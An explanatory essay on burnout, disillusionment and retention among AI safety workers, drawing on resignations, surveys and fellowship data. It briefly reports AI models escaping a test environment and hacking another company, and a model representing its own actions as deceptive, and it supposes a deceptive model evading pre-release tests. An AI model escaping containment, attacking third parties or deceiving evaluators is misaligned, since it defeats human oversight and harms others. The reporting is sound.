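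He gave no example, and confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing the internal documents in which he had written more about it. He also praised his colleagues' kindness and their willingness to make difficult decisions, and said he had achieved what he wanted there. He warned of peril from many connected crises as well as AI. He hoped to study poetry, and he announced a period of silence to "rest, reflect, and integrate", which might appeal equally to someone who was tired or someone who had changed their mind. His letter is fair evidence that a conflict over values contributed to his decision, but it contains very little about what Anthropic did.

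On 5 October 2026 New York Magazine published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the interviews, says that these people already knew AI was risky when they joined, that some joined because of the risk, and that they later lost trust in the companies and their leaders.

Jeff Wu worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to ensure that smarter-than-human AI follows human wishes. He moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. In his account, OpenAI emphasised AI's benefits and therefore played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic emphasised the danger and needed to see its competitors as evil. Both lines of reasoning led the companies to build more powerful AI.

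Daniel Kokotajlo, who did governance research at OpenAI until 2024, said its leaders were good at listening carefully, agreeing and then doing nothing. He calls the companies' reasoning a moral debt. A company gathers power now, through work it admits is dangerous, and promises to use that power for good later. It can put off keeping that promise as long as a competitor is still racing. This makes it hard for an employee to know when to give up, because the company may never clearly break its promise.

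The eight interviewees left at different times and for different reasons, and they didn't all work on safety. Pamela Mishkin, for example, had led economic research at OpenAI and was worried about AI's effect on jobs. Because all eight had left and were willing to talk to a magazine, their interviews can't show how many of their former colleagues agree with them.

Jacob Coxon, another of the eight, worked on training models, not on safety. He spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September 2026 in a post on X, which Revkin (2026) reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but felt they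 had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

Coxon made up his mind after talking to Anthropic's head of research about the plan for the coming year, according to 不懂经. He had assumed that all of society would take AI seriously as superintelligence approached. Instead he found that some people at the company no longer expected regulation to arrive in time, and had even less hope of international cooperation.

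In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared the race would force it to cut corners later. So his judgement was largely a forecast, and people with inside knowledge can get forecasts wrong. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, whose reply appears in Osterhout (2026), *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". But Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and his three years in the industry gave him more to go on than Bremmer implied.

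### Research that has no bearing on the danger

A person can trust their employer completely and still decide that their own project is useless. One researcher with four years in AI safety was giving a talk in Paris about the risks of AI and interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. Someone in the audience asked what the point of interpretability was. The researcher froze, then gave an answer they didn't really believe. For months they had been telling people that interpretability was fine to work on, without asking how it would prevent a catastrophe.

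The researcher eventually tried to work backwards from the disaster, writing down the events that would lead to it and looking for one that their research could prevent. Suppose a company trains a deceptive model, its tests miss the deception, and it releases the model. A method for detecting deception inside a model could help with the testing, but only if it works on the newest models, the company uses it, and a bad result stops the release. The researcher couldn't connect their own work to any such chain of events and moved into policy.

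A reader objected that telling trustworthy models from deceptive ones would be extremely useful, particularly if models' written reasoning stops revealing their plans. The reader pointed out that Anthropic had examined the internal activity of early versions of its Claude Mythos model and found signs that the model represented its own actions as deceptive, even where its text left this unclear. This is a good reply to the claim that all interpretability is pointless, but the researcher had mainly criticised their own approach to it. That criticism could be right even if the field as a whole is valuable.

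The researcher also regained faith in testing AI models. They had once argued publicly that it might do more harm than good, because the tests made companies look responsible and had never stopped or delayed a release. Then the European Union's AI Act gave tests some legal force, at least on paper, and the researcher's organisation now runs tests for it. A new law changed their mind, which supports the view that their earlier doubt was a judgement about testing.

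### Help that may do harm

It is harder to recover from the conclusion that one's help is making things worse. Someone who joined an effective altruist organisation straight from college has described coming to this conclusion. The organisation worked with governments on expensive projects around the world, so the job wasn't in AI safety. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, collapsed in November 2022. Around the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic were beginning to race each other. To the writer, all the money and effort put into AI safety seemed mainly to have sped AI up.

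The writer quit that month, feeling "burned out and disillusioned", and has done nothing in the movement since. For years they felt vaguely guilty and thought they had been selfish or lazy. They no longer feel guilty, and they connect this to a talk with a friend, who said it was plausible that people who take the risk from AI seriously should just stop working on AI.

AI safety work may do harm in several ways. A fellowship may train people who then take jobs making models more powerful. A company may use a discovery about how models work to improve its products. Respected safety staff may make a reckless company look careful. But nobody can observe how fast AI would have developed without the safety movement, so it is very difficult to tell whether these harms outweigh the benefits.

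One reader thought the essay combined two claims. The reader agreed that some people in AI safety probably should stop, but didn't think it followed that people should act only when they are certain of doing good, which is a very high bar. Another reader explained why AI safety might be riskier than most attempts to help. The case for a project often rests on slight differences between arguments, and its results may not be visible for years. Many people in the field also have friends at AI companies or funding from them, and arguments that suit those companies may spread more easily even if nobody lies. So this reader favoured smaller projects whose success or failure would be clear fairly soon.

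A third reader objected that if everyone with scruples leaves, the people most willing to take risks will be in charge. That may be true of a senior person at an AI company, but it is less convincing for a junior employee the company could easily replace. The writer's relief is also somewhat suspect, because someone who feels guilty about quitting has a motive to believe quitting was best for the world. Bengio described a similar motive among AI researchers who continue their work.

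### Reasons to stay

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). He added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence aligned with human wishes, and isn't clearly on track to get one. Yet Hubinger stayed at the company, which he said was "trying its best" (Financial Express, *‘I resigned from Anthropic’*, 2026). He thinks today's models pose little risk and is worried about the superintelligence that could follow once AI improves itself.

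People who stay argue that somebody will build superintelligence whether or not they help. Samuel Marks, who leads another team at Anthropic, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. On this view, the most careful people should work at a leading company, where they can study the newest models and influence what happens to them. If they resign, someone less careful may replace them. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, makes this argument in the title of "You can't do safety from second place", which is among the readings listed with Shapira's *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (2026).

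Some of these people don't enjoy the work. Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, describes employees who would rather be doing anything else but go in every morning because they believe that without them AI will kill everyone. They might find it very hard to tell whether they are staying out of duty or because they are unable to leave.

Hassabis has a more personal version of the argument. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner recounts that Hassabis first wanted formal safety guarantees from Google, but later decided to build trust with its leaders so that he could help decide safety questions when they came up. Turner replies, "What steering?" He thinks the Pentagon contract may have been the clearest red line Google's AI work will ever face, and employees with ethical concerns won no binding provisions. He adds that people who sign a pledge and then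 stay after their company appears to break it give others little reason to believe their next pledge.

One contract isn't enough to judge everything Hassabis achieved, and Turner concedes that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms also shows that people inside a company can sometimes hold to their principles at great risk to the business. Turner accepts this but concludes that society can't rely on people doing so, and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws.

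Coxon and Hubinger largely agree about the danger, so their choices depend more on what they think a person can change from inside. Staying makes sense if the replacement would be worse and if the person can influence decisions that matter. Ruth could test this by writing down one decision she hopes to influence in the next year and what she will do if it goes the other way. Otherwise she may stay indefinitely, because there will probably always be a less responsible competitor to give her a reason to stay.

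People also stay for reasons that have little to do with strategy. According to 不懂经, Coxon said that working at a lab was a way of coping with helplessness, because watching the next model being trained made him feel a little safer. Kokotajlo remembered a researcher telling him that he was nobody now, and asking who would protect him.

Leaving an employer doesn't always mean condemning it, either, and some people who leave keep working on AI safety. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse spent a year as a communications officer at AISI, then went independent so that she could speak freely about AI. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, founded an organisation that aims to audit AI companies from outside.

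### Warnings and marketing

Many people outside the industry suspect that talk of extinction is a sales technique. An AI that could end the world must be very powerful, so a warning about it may also impress investors. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) grants that AI companies are flawed messengers who can reasonably be accused of marketing, shifting blame or seeking rules that favour themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned, and Osterhout notes that some people called his post a marketing ploy.

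Coxon answered that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation for Anthropic. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity in the company would have vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but his post accused OpenAI of recklessness too. He also claimed that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the fear were a publicity campaign.

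The suspicion is more reasonable when a company's own leaders give the warning. Even then, Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence would be an odd way to advertise the company. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, thinks the public should take the warnings seriously. Coxon's lost equity is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it isn't evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

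### Unease among those who stayed

Coxon's post became famous partly because many of his colleagues were already worried. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The same month, AI company employees warned in an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control it, and asked for tools to slow down automated AI development. HRD's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'* reports more than 1,100 signatures, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nolan reports more than 1,300.

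After Coxon resigned, an Anthropic employee wrote in a company chat that he "took the group chat public". A New York Times report, republished in The Straits Times as *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, drew on accounts from a dozen employees at several companies. Some were urging executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. Others joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Mishkin also encouraged people who stayed to ask how they could use their leverage.

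Executives were also asking for restraint. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead no matter the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed.

The petition can't be used as a count of disillusioned safety workers, because its signers came from across the AI companies and signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. Amodei signed it and presumably hadn't lost faith in his own company, so some of the other signers may also have objected to the race more than to their employer. But more than a thousand people shared at least part of the leavers' worry while still doing their jobs, which makes it hard to explain the worry as a symptom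 of exhaustion in a few people who quit.

### Telling a judgement from burnout

Rest should relieve burnout, at least for a while, but only a changed plan or employer should relieve a well-founded loss of faith. Suppose Ruth takes three months of paid leave and returns to the same job. If she comes back thinking that her tests matter after all, exhaustion had probably affected her judgement. If she comes back rested and still thinks that no warning will ever delay a launch, another three months off would not help. Suppose instead that she takes no leave, but the company agrees to postpone any launch that fails her tests. If her enthusiasm returns within weeks, tiredness was probably not the main problem.

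Turner passes a rough version of this test. When Google signed the contract, he found he could no longer work. "My brain said 'no,'" he wrote, which on its own could describe either exhaustion or a moral objection. But he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team, accepted unemployment and now describes himself as an independent alignment researcher. He seems to have lost his motivation to work for Google, but not to work on AI safety.

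Real cases are rarely this clear, because people who resign change many things at once. They usually get a different manager and different hours, and perhaps take a month off between jobs. Maslach and Leiter also count a conflict of values among the causes of burnout, so moving to a company one believes in could cure burnout itself. If rest doesn't help, the cause may be depression rather than a sound judgement.

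The conclusion itself can help distinguish a judgement from a symptom. A judgement about work is usually specific enough to be proved wrong. Turner said in advance what he expected Google to do, and Ruth can say which event would change her mind. Hopelessness about every possible job is more likely to be a symptom, as Woods pointed out. Ruth could also ask a well-rested colleague to read the same eleven reports, to check whether the colleague reaches the same conclusion.

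Burnout can lead to disillusionment. An exhausted Ruth, for example, might forget a report that had led engineers to fix a serious fault. But overwork can also delay a sound judgement. David Robinson, who left OpenAI after three and a half years, had been responsible for the safety reports on twelve major releases. According to 不懂经's summary of his essay for The Atlantic, he recalled that he and his colleagues hurried from one launch to the next with very little time to consider fundamental changes. The researcher who froze in Paris had at times worked 80-hour weeks, and had given up so much piano practice that they forgot how to play. They had thought a friend lazy for advising them to slow down, but later decided the friend was right.

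Disillusionment can cause burnout too. People who stay in a job they no longer believe in, for the salary or a visa, have to force themselves through it. Those who try to reform their employer before leaving do so on top of their normal work. Turner, for example, ran his campaign for months, partly in his holidays, and senior colleagues mostly ignored him. People who come to believe that they have been helping to cause the danger may also suffer the guilt and shame of moral injury.

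Coxon could state and defend his reasons for leaving, but he told The New York Times that the decision was "mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped".

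## How common burnout is, and who leaves

All four explanations depend on the assumption that people in AI safety are unusually distressed. If they burn out about as often as other ambitious people their age, there is much less to explain, and the explanation may not need to include fear of extinction. Personal accounts can't settle this, because any field of a few thousand people will include some who are miserable and willing to write about it.

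### The survey by Greenberg's team

The most useful figures so far come from a 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg's organisation, Clearer Thinking. In an open post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it invited anyone who worked, or used to work, on high-impact problems to answer anonymously about the "psychological challenges" of that work. The examples given included AI safety, climate change, animal welfare, global health and nuclear safety.

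Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some skipped the optional ones and others stopped partway. Rodriguez (2026) puts the sample at about 80. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

Respondents picked the challenges they faced from a list, and the median person picked six. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that 68% reported trouble switching off from work, 60% imposter syndrome, 59% burnout, 56% guilt and 54% anxiety or worry. Of all respondents, 52% said their difficulties at least moderately hurt their productivity, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. But Greenberg said very few seemed to have a clinical disorder such as major depression or generalised anxiety disorder.

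A junior lawyer might have most of these complaints too. Only 22% picked fear of death, which one might expect to be common among people who think AI could kill everyone. This is only weak evidence against the view that the stakes exhaust people, because someone could worry about their children's deaths rather than their own. Guilt about resting is also what one would expect if that view were right.

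The figures also combine people working on different causes. Factory farm investigators see suffering that is already happening, while AI safety researchers worry about something that may never happen. If 70% of animal advocates and 50% of people in AI safety were burning out, the combined figure could still be 59%.

### How far to trust the 59%

Even if the 80 or so respondents were a random sample of everyone who works on these problems, the 59% figure for burnout would have a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 70%. The margin would be about 12 points with 60 respondents and 9 points with 110. Only six points separate imposter syndrome, burnout, guilt and anxiety, so their order means very little.

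A bigger problem is that the respondents weren't a random sample. The invitation said the survey was about psychological challenges, which would probably interest people who had some. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people read the post and 320 of them have experienced burnout. If 15% of those 320 respond, but only 5% of the other 680, the survey gets 48 people who have experienced burnout and 34 who haven't. The rate of burnout is then 59% among the 82 respondents, compared with 32% among everyone who read the post.

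The bias could also run the other way. Exhausted people may not want to fill in another form, and if they were half as likely as others to respond, a result of 59% would imply a true rate of about 74%. A larger survey with the same kind of invitation would shrink the 11-point margin but not the bias.

The survey was open to people who had left, but someone who quit in disgust two years ago has probably stopped reading the Effective Altruism Forum. If the people with the worst burnout tended to leave, the survey will have missed many of them.

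It's still reasonable to conclude that burnout is a real problem here. About 47 of 80 respondents reported it, which is a lot for a small field, even if many of them worked on other causes. The survey can't provide a burnout rate for AI safety or show that the rate is unusual.

### Postdocs and doctoral students

The reader of Hazell's post suspected that AI safety people simply live like young academics, and looked for academic surveys to compare with Greenberg's. The closest match is on thoughts of leaving. Nature (2020) polled more than 7,600 postdocs in 93 countries in the summer of 2020, and 51% had considered leaving active research because of work-related mental health concerns. In the same poll, 23% had sought help for anxiety or depression caused by their work, and another 26% wanted help but hadn't sought it.

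The share of postdocs who had considered leaving was six points higher than the 45% of Greenberg's respondents who had considered leaving or cutting back, but this is weak evidence that postdocs are worse off. The gap is well within the survey's margin of error, and the postdocs answered during the first months of the pandemic, when laboratories had closed and universities were freezing recruitment. Six in ten thought the pandemic had damaged their career prospects. On the other hand, Greenberg's figure includes people who had only considered cutting back, which is a smaller step than leaving, so a question about leaving alone would probably have shown a wider gap. Like Greenberg's respondents, the postdocs had chosen to take part, so the two surveys probably share the same bias, though not necessarily to the same degree.

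Research Professional News' *Majority of junior-level academics are thinking about quitting, survey finds* covers a 2023 survey of 11,371 German academics. Among postdocs on fixed-term contracts, 71% were unhappy and would consider resigning, while one in five professors were dissatisfied. This fits the view that insecure work wears people down, but professors are also older and better paid, and many academics who hated the work will have left before becoming professors.

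Supervision seems to matter too. More than 3,700 doctoral students answered the survey behind Nature's *What makes PhD students happy?* (2025), and those whose supervisors made a conscious effort to support and mentor them were more satisfied. Satisfied students may describe their supervisors more generously, so this doesn't prove that better supervision would make the others happier. It is still a reason to take the complaints about untrained managers in AI safety more seriously.

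These academics didn't have to believe a catastrophe was coming to feel as they did, so the 45% figure for Greenberg's respondents doesn't by itself need a special explanation.

### Ticking a list and scoring on a scale

Comparisons are much less reliable when one group picked problems from a list and the other completed a symptom scale. On the PHQ-9, a common depression scale, people rate how often nine symptoms have bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". Researchers add up the ratings and usually count anyone who scores 10 or more out of 27 as having clinically significant symptoms.

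People can pick "burnout" from a list regardless of when they had it, how often or how severely. Greenberg says it can mean anything from lost motivation to feeling too stressed to function. One person might pick it because of two bad weeks last spring, and another because they haven't been able to work since August. A list also reminds people of troubles they wouldn't have mentioned unprompted, which may help to explain why the median respondent picked six. But someone who thinks constant exhaustion is normal might not pick burnout and still score high on a burnout scale.

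The share of people counted as lonely in *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk often or sometimes feel lonely or disconnected* depends heavily on the wording. Of the 36 people who answered, three chose "never", seven "rarely", 12 "sometimes", 12 "often" and two "always". Counting only "often" and "always" gives 39%, and including "sometimes" gives 72%. If the organiser had asked only whether people had ever felt lonely, 92% would presumably have said yes.

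Mental health problems are also common in academic research. The University of British Columbia (UBC) Postdoctoral Association (2025) cites a national survey in which 79% of Canadian postdocs reported mental health issues. Symptom scales usually produce much lower numbers. Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation*, pooled 16 studies of 23,469 doctoral students and estimated that 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression. Their estimate for anxiety, based on nine studies, was 17%.

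Even among studies that used screening scales, estimates of depression ranged from 10% to 47%. Studies that used the PHQ-9 averaged 18%, while two large American surveys that used a different scale found 38% and 47%. Screening scales also identify about twice as many people as a structured clinical interview would, so the pooled 24% might correspond to about 12% with a diagnosis. That is close to the 13% to 15% that national surveys have found among young American adults. Satinsky and colleagues still conclude, with some reason, that doctoral students are worse off, because the student figures cover only the last week or two and the national figures cover a whole year.

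Surveys that ask whether people have sought help measure something different from surveys that score their symptoms. Inside Higher Ed reports that 36% of the 6,300 doctoral students in a Nature survey had sought help for anxiety or depression caused by their studies. It compares this with a 2018 study in which 39% of respondents, mostly doctoral students, scored in the moderate-to-severe range for depression, against 6% of the general population on the same scale. The similarity between the 36% and 39% figures may be a coincidence. In the research that Satinsky and colleagues reviewed, only about a quarter of students with mental health problems were receiving treatment, so those who seek help and those who score high must be partly different people.

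The 29% of Greenberg's respondents who picked "hopelessness or depression" can't be fairly compared with the 24% figure for doctoral students, so the two figures don't show that AI safety is slightly more depressing than a doctorate. If anything, Greenberg's remark that very few respondents seemed to have a clinical disorder suggests the opposite. But "very few" depends on the cut-off, and people with severe depression may not have finished the survey. A fair comparison would give both groups the same scale with the same cut-off.

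### Red-teamers and disturbing material

None of these surveys was designed to measure the strain on red-teamers, who pose as attackers and try to get a model to produce harmful output so that the developer can fix the weakness before someone exploits it. Many of them spend their days reading violent or hateful text and thinking up requests that will produce more of it.

Zevo Health's *The cost of thinking like a threat* (2026) describes a 2025 Microsoft study in which AI red-teamers experienced burnout, stress and desensitisation at levels similar to those of content moderators, who remove abusive posts from social media. Some red-teamers report poor sleep, irritability and emotional numbness. Others feel guilty about having imagined the things they asked the AI for, which the article links to moral injury.

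Zevo Health sells wellbeing support to employers with this kind of staff, and it gives neither a sample size nor a burnout rate for the Microsoft study. Its comparison with combat and crisis work goes further than the evidence it presents. But the basic claim is believable, because the work and the harm it causes resemble those of content moderation.

This strain comes from the material and doesn't depend on beliefs about the future. A red-teamer who thinks the idea of human extinction is silly can still be unable to forget what a model wrote about a child. Zevo Health recommends rotating people between tasks, giving them breaks from the worst material and blurring images. These measures would do nothing for a theorist who expects extinction within five years but may never see a disturbing sentence at work. A survey that grouped red-teamers and theorists under "AI safety" could find the same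 burnout rate in both without showing that they need different help.

### How many people stay

If burnout drives many people out of AI safety, it should lower retention, the share of people who stay in the field after entering it. Most of the available figures cover fellowship alumni, because fellowships keep lists of them and want to show funders that the training worked.

MATS's figure for the share of its alumni working in the field has changed over time. In a 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents were still in the field. An advertisement for the summer 2026 programme, published when MATS had trained 446 fellows, put the share working directly in AI safety or security at about 80%. MATS's home page, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, gave the same figure in mid-2026, when the number of researchers had grown to 527. By September, MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment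 & security* gave 75%, with 631 participants. MATS's application page specifies that the 75% refers to alumni from before 2026.

The drop from 80% to 75% might mean that people left during the summer. It could equally mean that MATS recounted after repeating an outdated number, or that it changed who qualifies. MATS published both percentages without explaining how it counted, though it deserves some credit for replacing the higher figure with a less flattering one.

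In the 2024 survey, 72 alumni responded, 46% of those MATS asked, which implies that it asked about 157. Of the 72, 56 (78%) were still in the field. If all the non-respondents had left, retention would have been 36%, and if they had all stayed, it would have been 90%. Neither extreme is likely, but alumni who have left the field have less reason to answer the survey, so the true rate was probably below 78%.

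Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* uses LinkedIn, so it doesn't depend on people answering emails. Of 647 people who listed one of nine fellowships, including MATS, on their profiles, Clay found that around 80% still worked in AI safety. This agrees with the MATS figure but gives it only limited support, because Clay produced the number quickly, using AI tools and a personal judgement about what counts as AI safety, and presents it as a rough indication.

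The LinkedIn profiles also cover only a third to a half of all alumni, by Clay's estimate. One commenter pointed out that they included only 218 people from MATS, which claimed 446. The commenter suspected that many of the missing people had left AI safety and no longer bothered to list a fellowship that means nothing to their new employers. If the profiles cover 40% of alumni and only half of the rest are still in the field, retention would be 62% rather than 80%.

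A rough comparison suggests that people leave AI safety faster than scientists leave academia. Technology Networks' *Almost 50% of Scientists Are Leaving Academia Within 10 Years* puts the academic figure at nearly half over a decade. If half leave at a steady rate, about 27% leave in the first four and a half years, which is roughly as long as MATS has existed. MATS has lost 25% of its alumni, but most of them finished much more recently than that.

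That comparison is unfair to MATS, though, because the scientists had already begun academic careers, whereas many MATS fellows were trying out a field in which they had never held a job. Doctoral students are a closer match, and Satinsky and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 50% of them drop out, depending on the country and subject. But a doctorate takes years and a fellowship about three months, so a fellowship is much easier to finish. The safest conclusion is that most fellows stay for at least a while, and that nobody has shown that they leave at an unusually high or low rate.

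Fellows are also a selected group. MATS rejects more than 90% of applicants, and those it accepts have mentors and contacts that most career changers lack. Retention may be far worse among people who retrain alone, like the software developer who moved into AI policy, but nobody keeps a list of them.

### Staying without a stable job

MATS also surveyed the 36 people who went through a four-month extension in 2024. About five months after it ended, 18 responded, three of whom were unemployed. The 17% unemployment rate that has since come up in discussions of the field is based on those 18 people, a very small sample. The rate for the whole group could have been anywhere from 8%, if everyone who didn't respond had found work, to 58%, if none of them had.

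The other 15 were all doing at least some work related to safety, so this group's retention rate would be 83%, higher than any figure on MATS's home page. But only about three of them had found work at established organisations. Six were independent researchers, four were doing doctorates, and one had co-founded a new safety organisation. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, and MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to do so and succeeded. One person got a technical job at such a company, but not in safety.

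An independent researcher with two months of grant money left therefore counts as retained, the same as someone with a permanent job at Google DeepMind. The 2024 alumni survey also groups them together. Its 78% combines 49% who were working or interning in the field and 29% who were doing independent research, so more than a third of the people who had stayed were on their own. Some of them will have preferred that. But most of the 16 people who completed a survey at the end of the extension worried about how few jobs there were, and most of those considering independent work also worried about its stability. Some felt they were taking large personal and professional risks to get into AI safety.

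Repeat fellowships may be another sign of instability. Clay found that 139 of the 647 alumni (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so 13 had done both. Only 6.9% of MATS alumni went on to another fellowship, compared with 20.2% of alumni of the ERA Fellowship, a similar programme that seems to act as a stepping stone to others.

People do second fellowships for different reasons. One commenter compared them to the several internships a student might do before graduating, which seems fair for a 23-year-old who wants to try policy after a summer of research. Another wondered how many return mainly for the money and would rather have a grant. A 38-year-old with a mortgage who takes a second three-month post because no employer replied is in a very different position from the 23-year-old, but both would appear in Clay's data as people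 with two fellowships. The true share of people with more than one fellowship is probably above 21.5%, since people tend to leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles.

MATS blamed the unemployment partly on a shortage of positions and partly on its own failure to help people make backup plans. It also described a lack of funding and colleagues as a high risk to wellbeing. A high retention rate could therefore hide a good deal of distress, because someone who keeps applying for a year while living on savings still counts as having stayed in the field.

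### Leaving without burning out

People leave AI safety for many reasons other than exhaustion. A grant runs out, a partner gets a job in another country, or a physicist is offered a professorship. Some decide they were never very good at research and are happier elsewhere. Others move to better-paid work on making models more powerful. Clay estimates that about 4.5% of alumni, or around 30 people, work at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. People disagree about whether these alumni have left AI safety, and they may be happy in their jobs.

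Many burned-out people also stay. In Greenberg's survey, many of the 45% who had considered cutting back or leaving were presumably still at work when they answered. Turner quit Google but kept working on alignment, so he would count as retained in figures for the field but not in figures for the company.

An analyst who used departures from the field to measure burnout could misclassify Ruth. If she resigned exhausted but now tests models at home without pay, she counts as retained, and the analyst would miss her burnout. If she went back to robotics, sleeps well and gives talks on AI risk at weekends, she counts as having left, and the analyst would wrongly record her as burned out.

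Burnout and leaving a field can coincide without being the same, as the experiences of former academics show. One scientist who contributed to Technology Networks' article had loved the research, but the environment left them "drained and disillusioned". Leaving felt like a defeat at first, but they quickly found work where their skills were valued and then rediscovered their passion for science. A retention figure would count this person only as a departure from academia.

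### A study that could separate the explanations

A better study would recruit career changers when they apply for their first fellowship and follow them for about three years. It would have to keep in touch with those who leave, paying them for their time if necessary, because existing figures tend to omit them.

Participants would complete the standard burnout questionnaire that Maslach co-wrote, along with a depression scale, at the start and every six months after. The researchers would need to define burnout in advance, since the choice of definition can greatly change the rate. They would also record how likely participants think extinction is and how soon, how many months of paid work they have left, how many of their friends work in the field, and whether they believe their own work is useful. Measuring how anxious people were before they entered the field would help show which problems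 they already had.

The hardest part of such a study is finding a comparison group. People narrowly rejected by a fellowship would be a good choice, because they probably resemble those narrowly accepted in talent, temperament and fear of AI. But rejection is upsetting, and some of them will get in later. MATS encourages people to reapply and says it often accepts candidates who have tried many times. So the study should also follow new postdocs in similar technical subjects, who have insecure work without the belief that everyone may die. Early-career climate scientists would be useful too, since many of them face both short contracts and a global danger, though the danger and the community are different.

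High stakes, insecure work and the culture of the field would each produce a different pattern of burnout. If people with permanent jobs burn out as often as people on grants, and those who expect extinction soon do worst in both groups, that would be good evidence that the stakes are responsible. If insecure work is the main cause, burnout scores should get worse as a contract nears its end and improve within months of a permanent offer, even for people whose timelines have shortened in the meantime. If the culture is wearing people down, someone who moves from a shared house in Berkeley to a city with few AI safety people, but keeps the same remote job, should recover.

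Identifying disillusionment would depend more on timing. If a person's belief in the work falls six months before exhaustion sets in, a judgement about the work is a plausible cause. The reverse order would suggest that tiredness had affected their view. Interviews with people who leave could reveal details that the questionnaires can't, such as the particular decision that made someone give up. An outsider should conduct them, since few people will tell a former manager the whole truth, and should repeat them a year later, when the person may see the decision differently. Confidentiality agreements will still prevent some former company staff from giving details.

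Such a study would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between burnout rates of 40% and 25%. To allow for a third dropping out, the researchers should start with 225 in each group, or 450 in total. Recruiting that many looks achievable if the large programmes cooperate, given the number of fellowship places each year. A single round of measurement can be cheap. The UBC Postdoctoral Association applied for 5,000 Canadian dollars to find out how many of the university's postdocs scored high for burnout and what might be linked to their stress.

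Even this design would not settle what causes burnout. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to believe in extinction, and anxious people may be more likely both to believe in it and to burn out. The causes may also interact, so that short contracts harm people who are terrified of AI much more than people who are relaxed about it. With 450 people, the study could detect a large difference of this kind but would probably miss a small one.

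Three years is also a long wait for participants who expect superintelligence sooner. But many fellowships and extensions end within a year, so the researchers wouldn't have to wait three years to compare people just before and just after their contracts ran out.

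## How people live with the stakes

Many people who fear that AI may kill everyone have published advice on living with that belief. Nearly all the support for this advice is testimony from people who tried a way of thinking and felt better. People who tried it and felt no better had less reason to write about it. Psychologists have tested some of the underlying techniques on other groups, such as people with depression or phobias, but nobody seems to have tested them on people in AI safety.

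### When weighing the evidence doesn't help

The CBT exercise of listing the evidence for and against a worrying thought works by correcting a mistake, so it may not help someone who has already weighed the evidence carefully. Suppose Ruth has read the arguments about AI for years and puts the chance of extinction at 10%. She lists the evidence on both sides, arrives at 10% again, and is just as frightened. If her therapist expected the number to fall and presses her, the session turns into a debate about AI for which Ruth is better prepared than the therapist.

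The exercise may still help people who never weighed the evidence themselves. In April 2022, after a burst of alarm on LessWrong, *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* began by advising readers to form their own expectations, because people easily absorb the forecasts of those they respect. Its longer sequel, *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (April 2025), adds that depression makes all predictions gloomier. Someone whose estimate jumped from 10% to 90% during a bad month has good reason to go through the evidence again.

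Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that everyone else should instead ask how much fear would be useful to them, whatever the size of the danger. The imaginary dial he offered Rodriguez comes from David Burns, who helped popularise CBT. Burns had noticed that patients resisted when they thought a therapist wanted to reduce their fear to zero, so he let them choose the level. Ruth could turn her fear most of the way down without changing her 10%.

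Greenberg also recommends acceptance, which Rodriguez summarises as no longer mentally rebelling against reality, so that one can act. He imagines a patient with about a year to live, who will probably die but can slightly improve the odds. A patient in denial may neglect treatment and has to keep fighting off the thought of death. Greenberg thinks it is healthier to admit that death is likely and still do everything that might prevent it. He compares this to adjusting to a loss of money. Having $7,000 feels terrible to someone who had $10,000 last week but wonderful to someone who had $4,000, so people suffer for longer if they keep comparing the present with what they used to expect.

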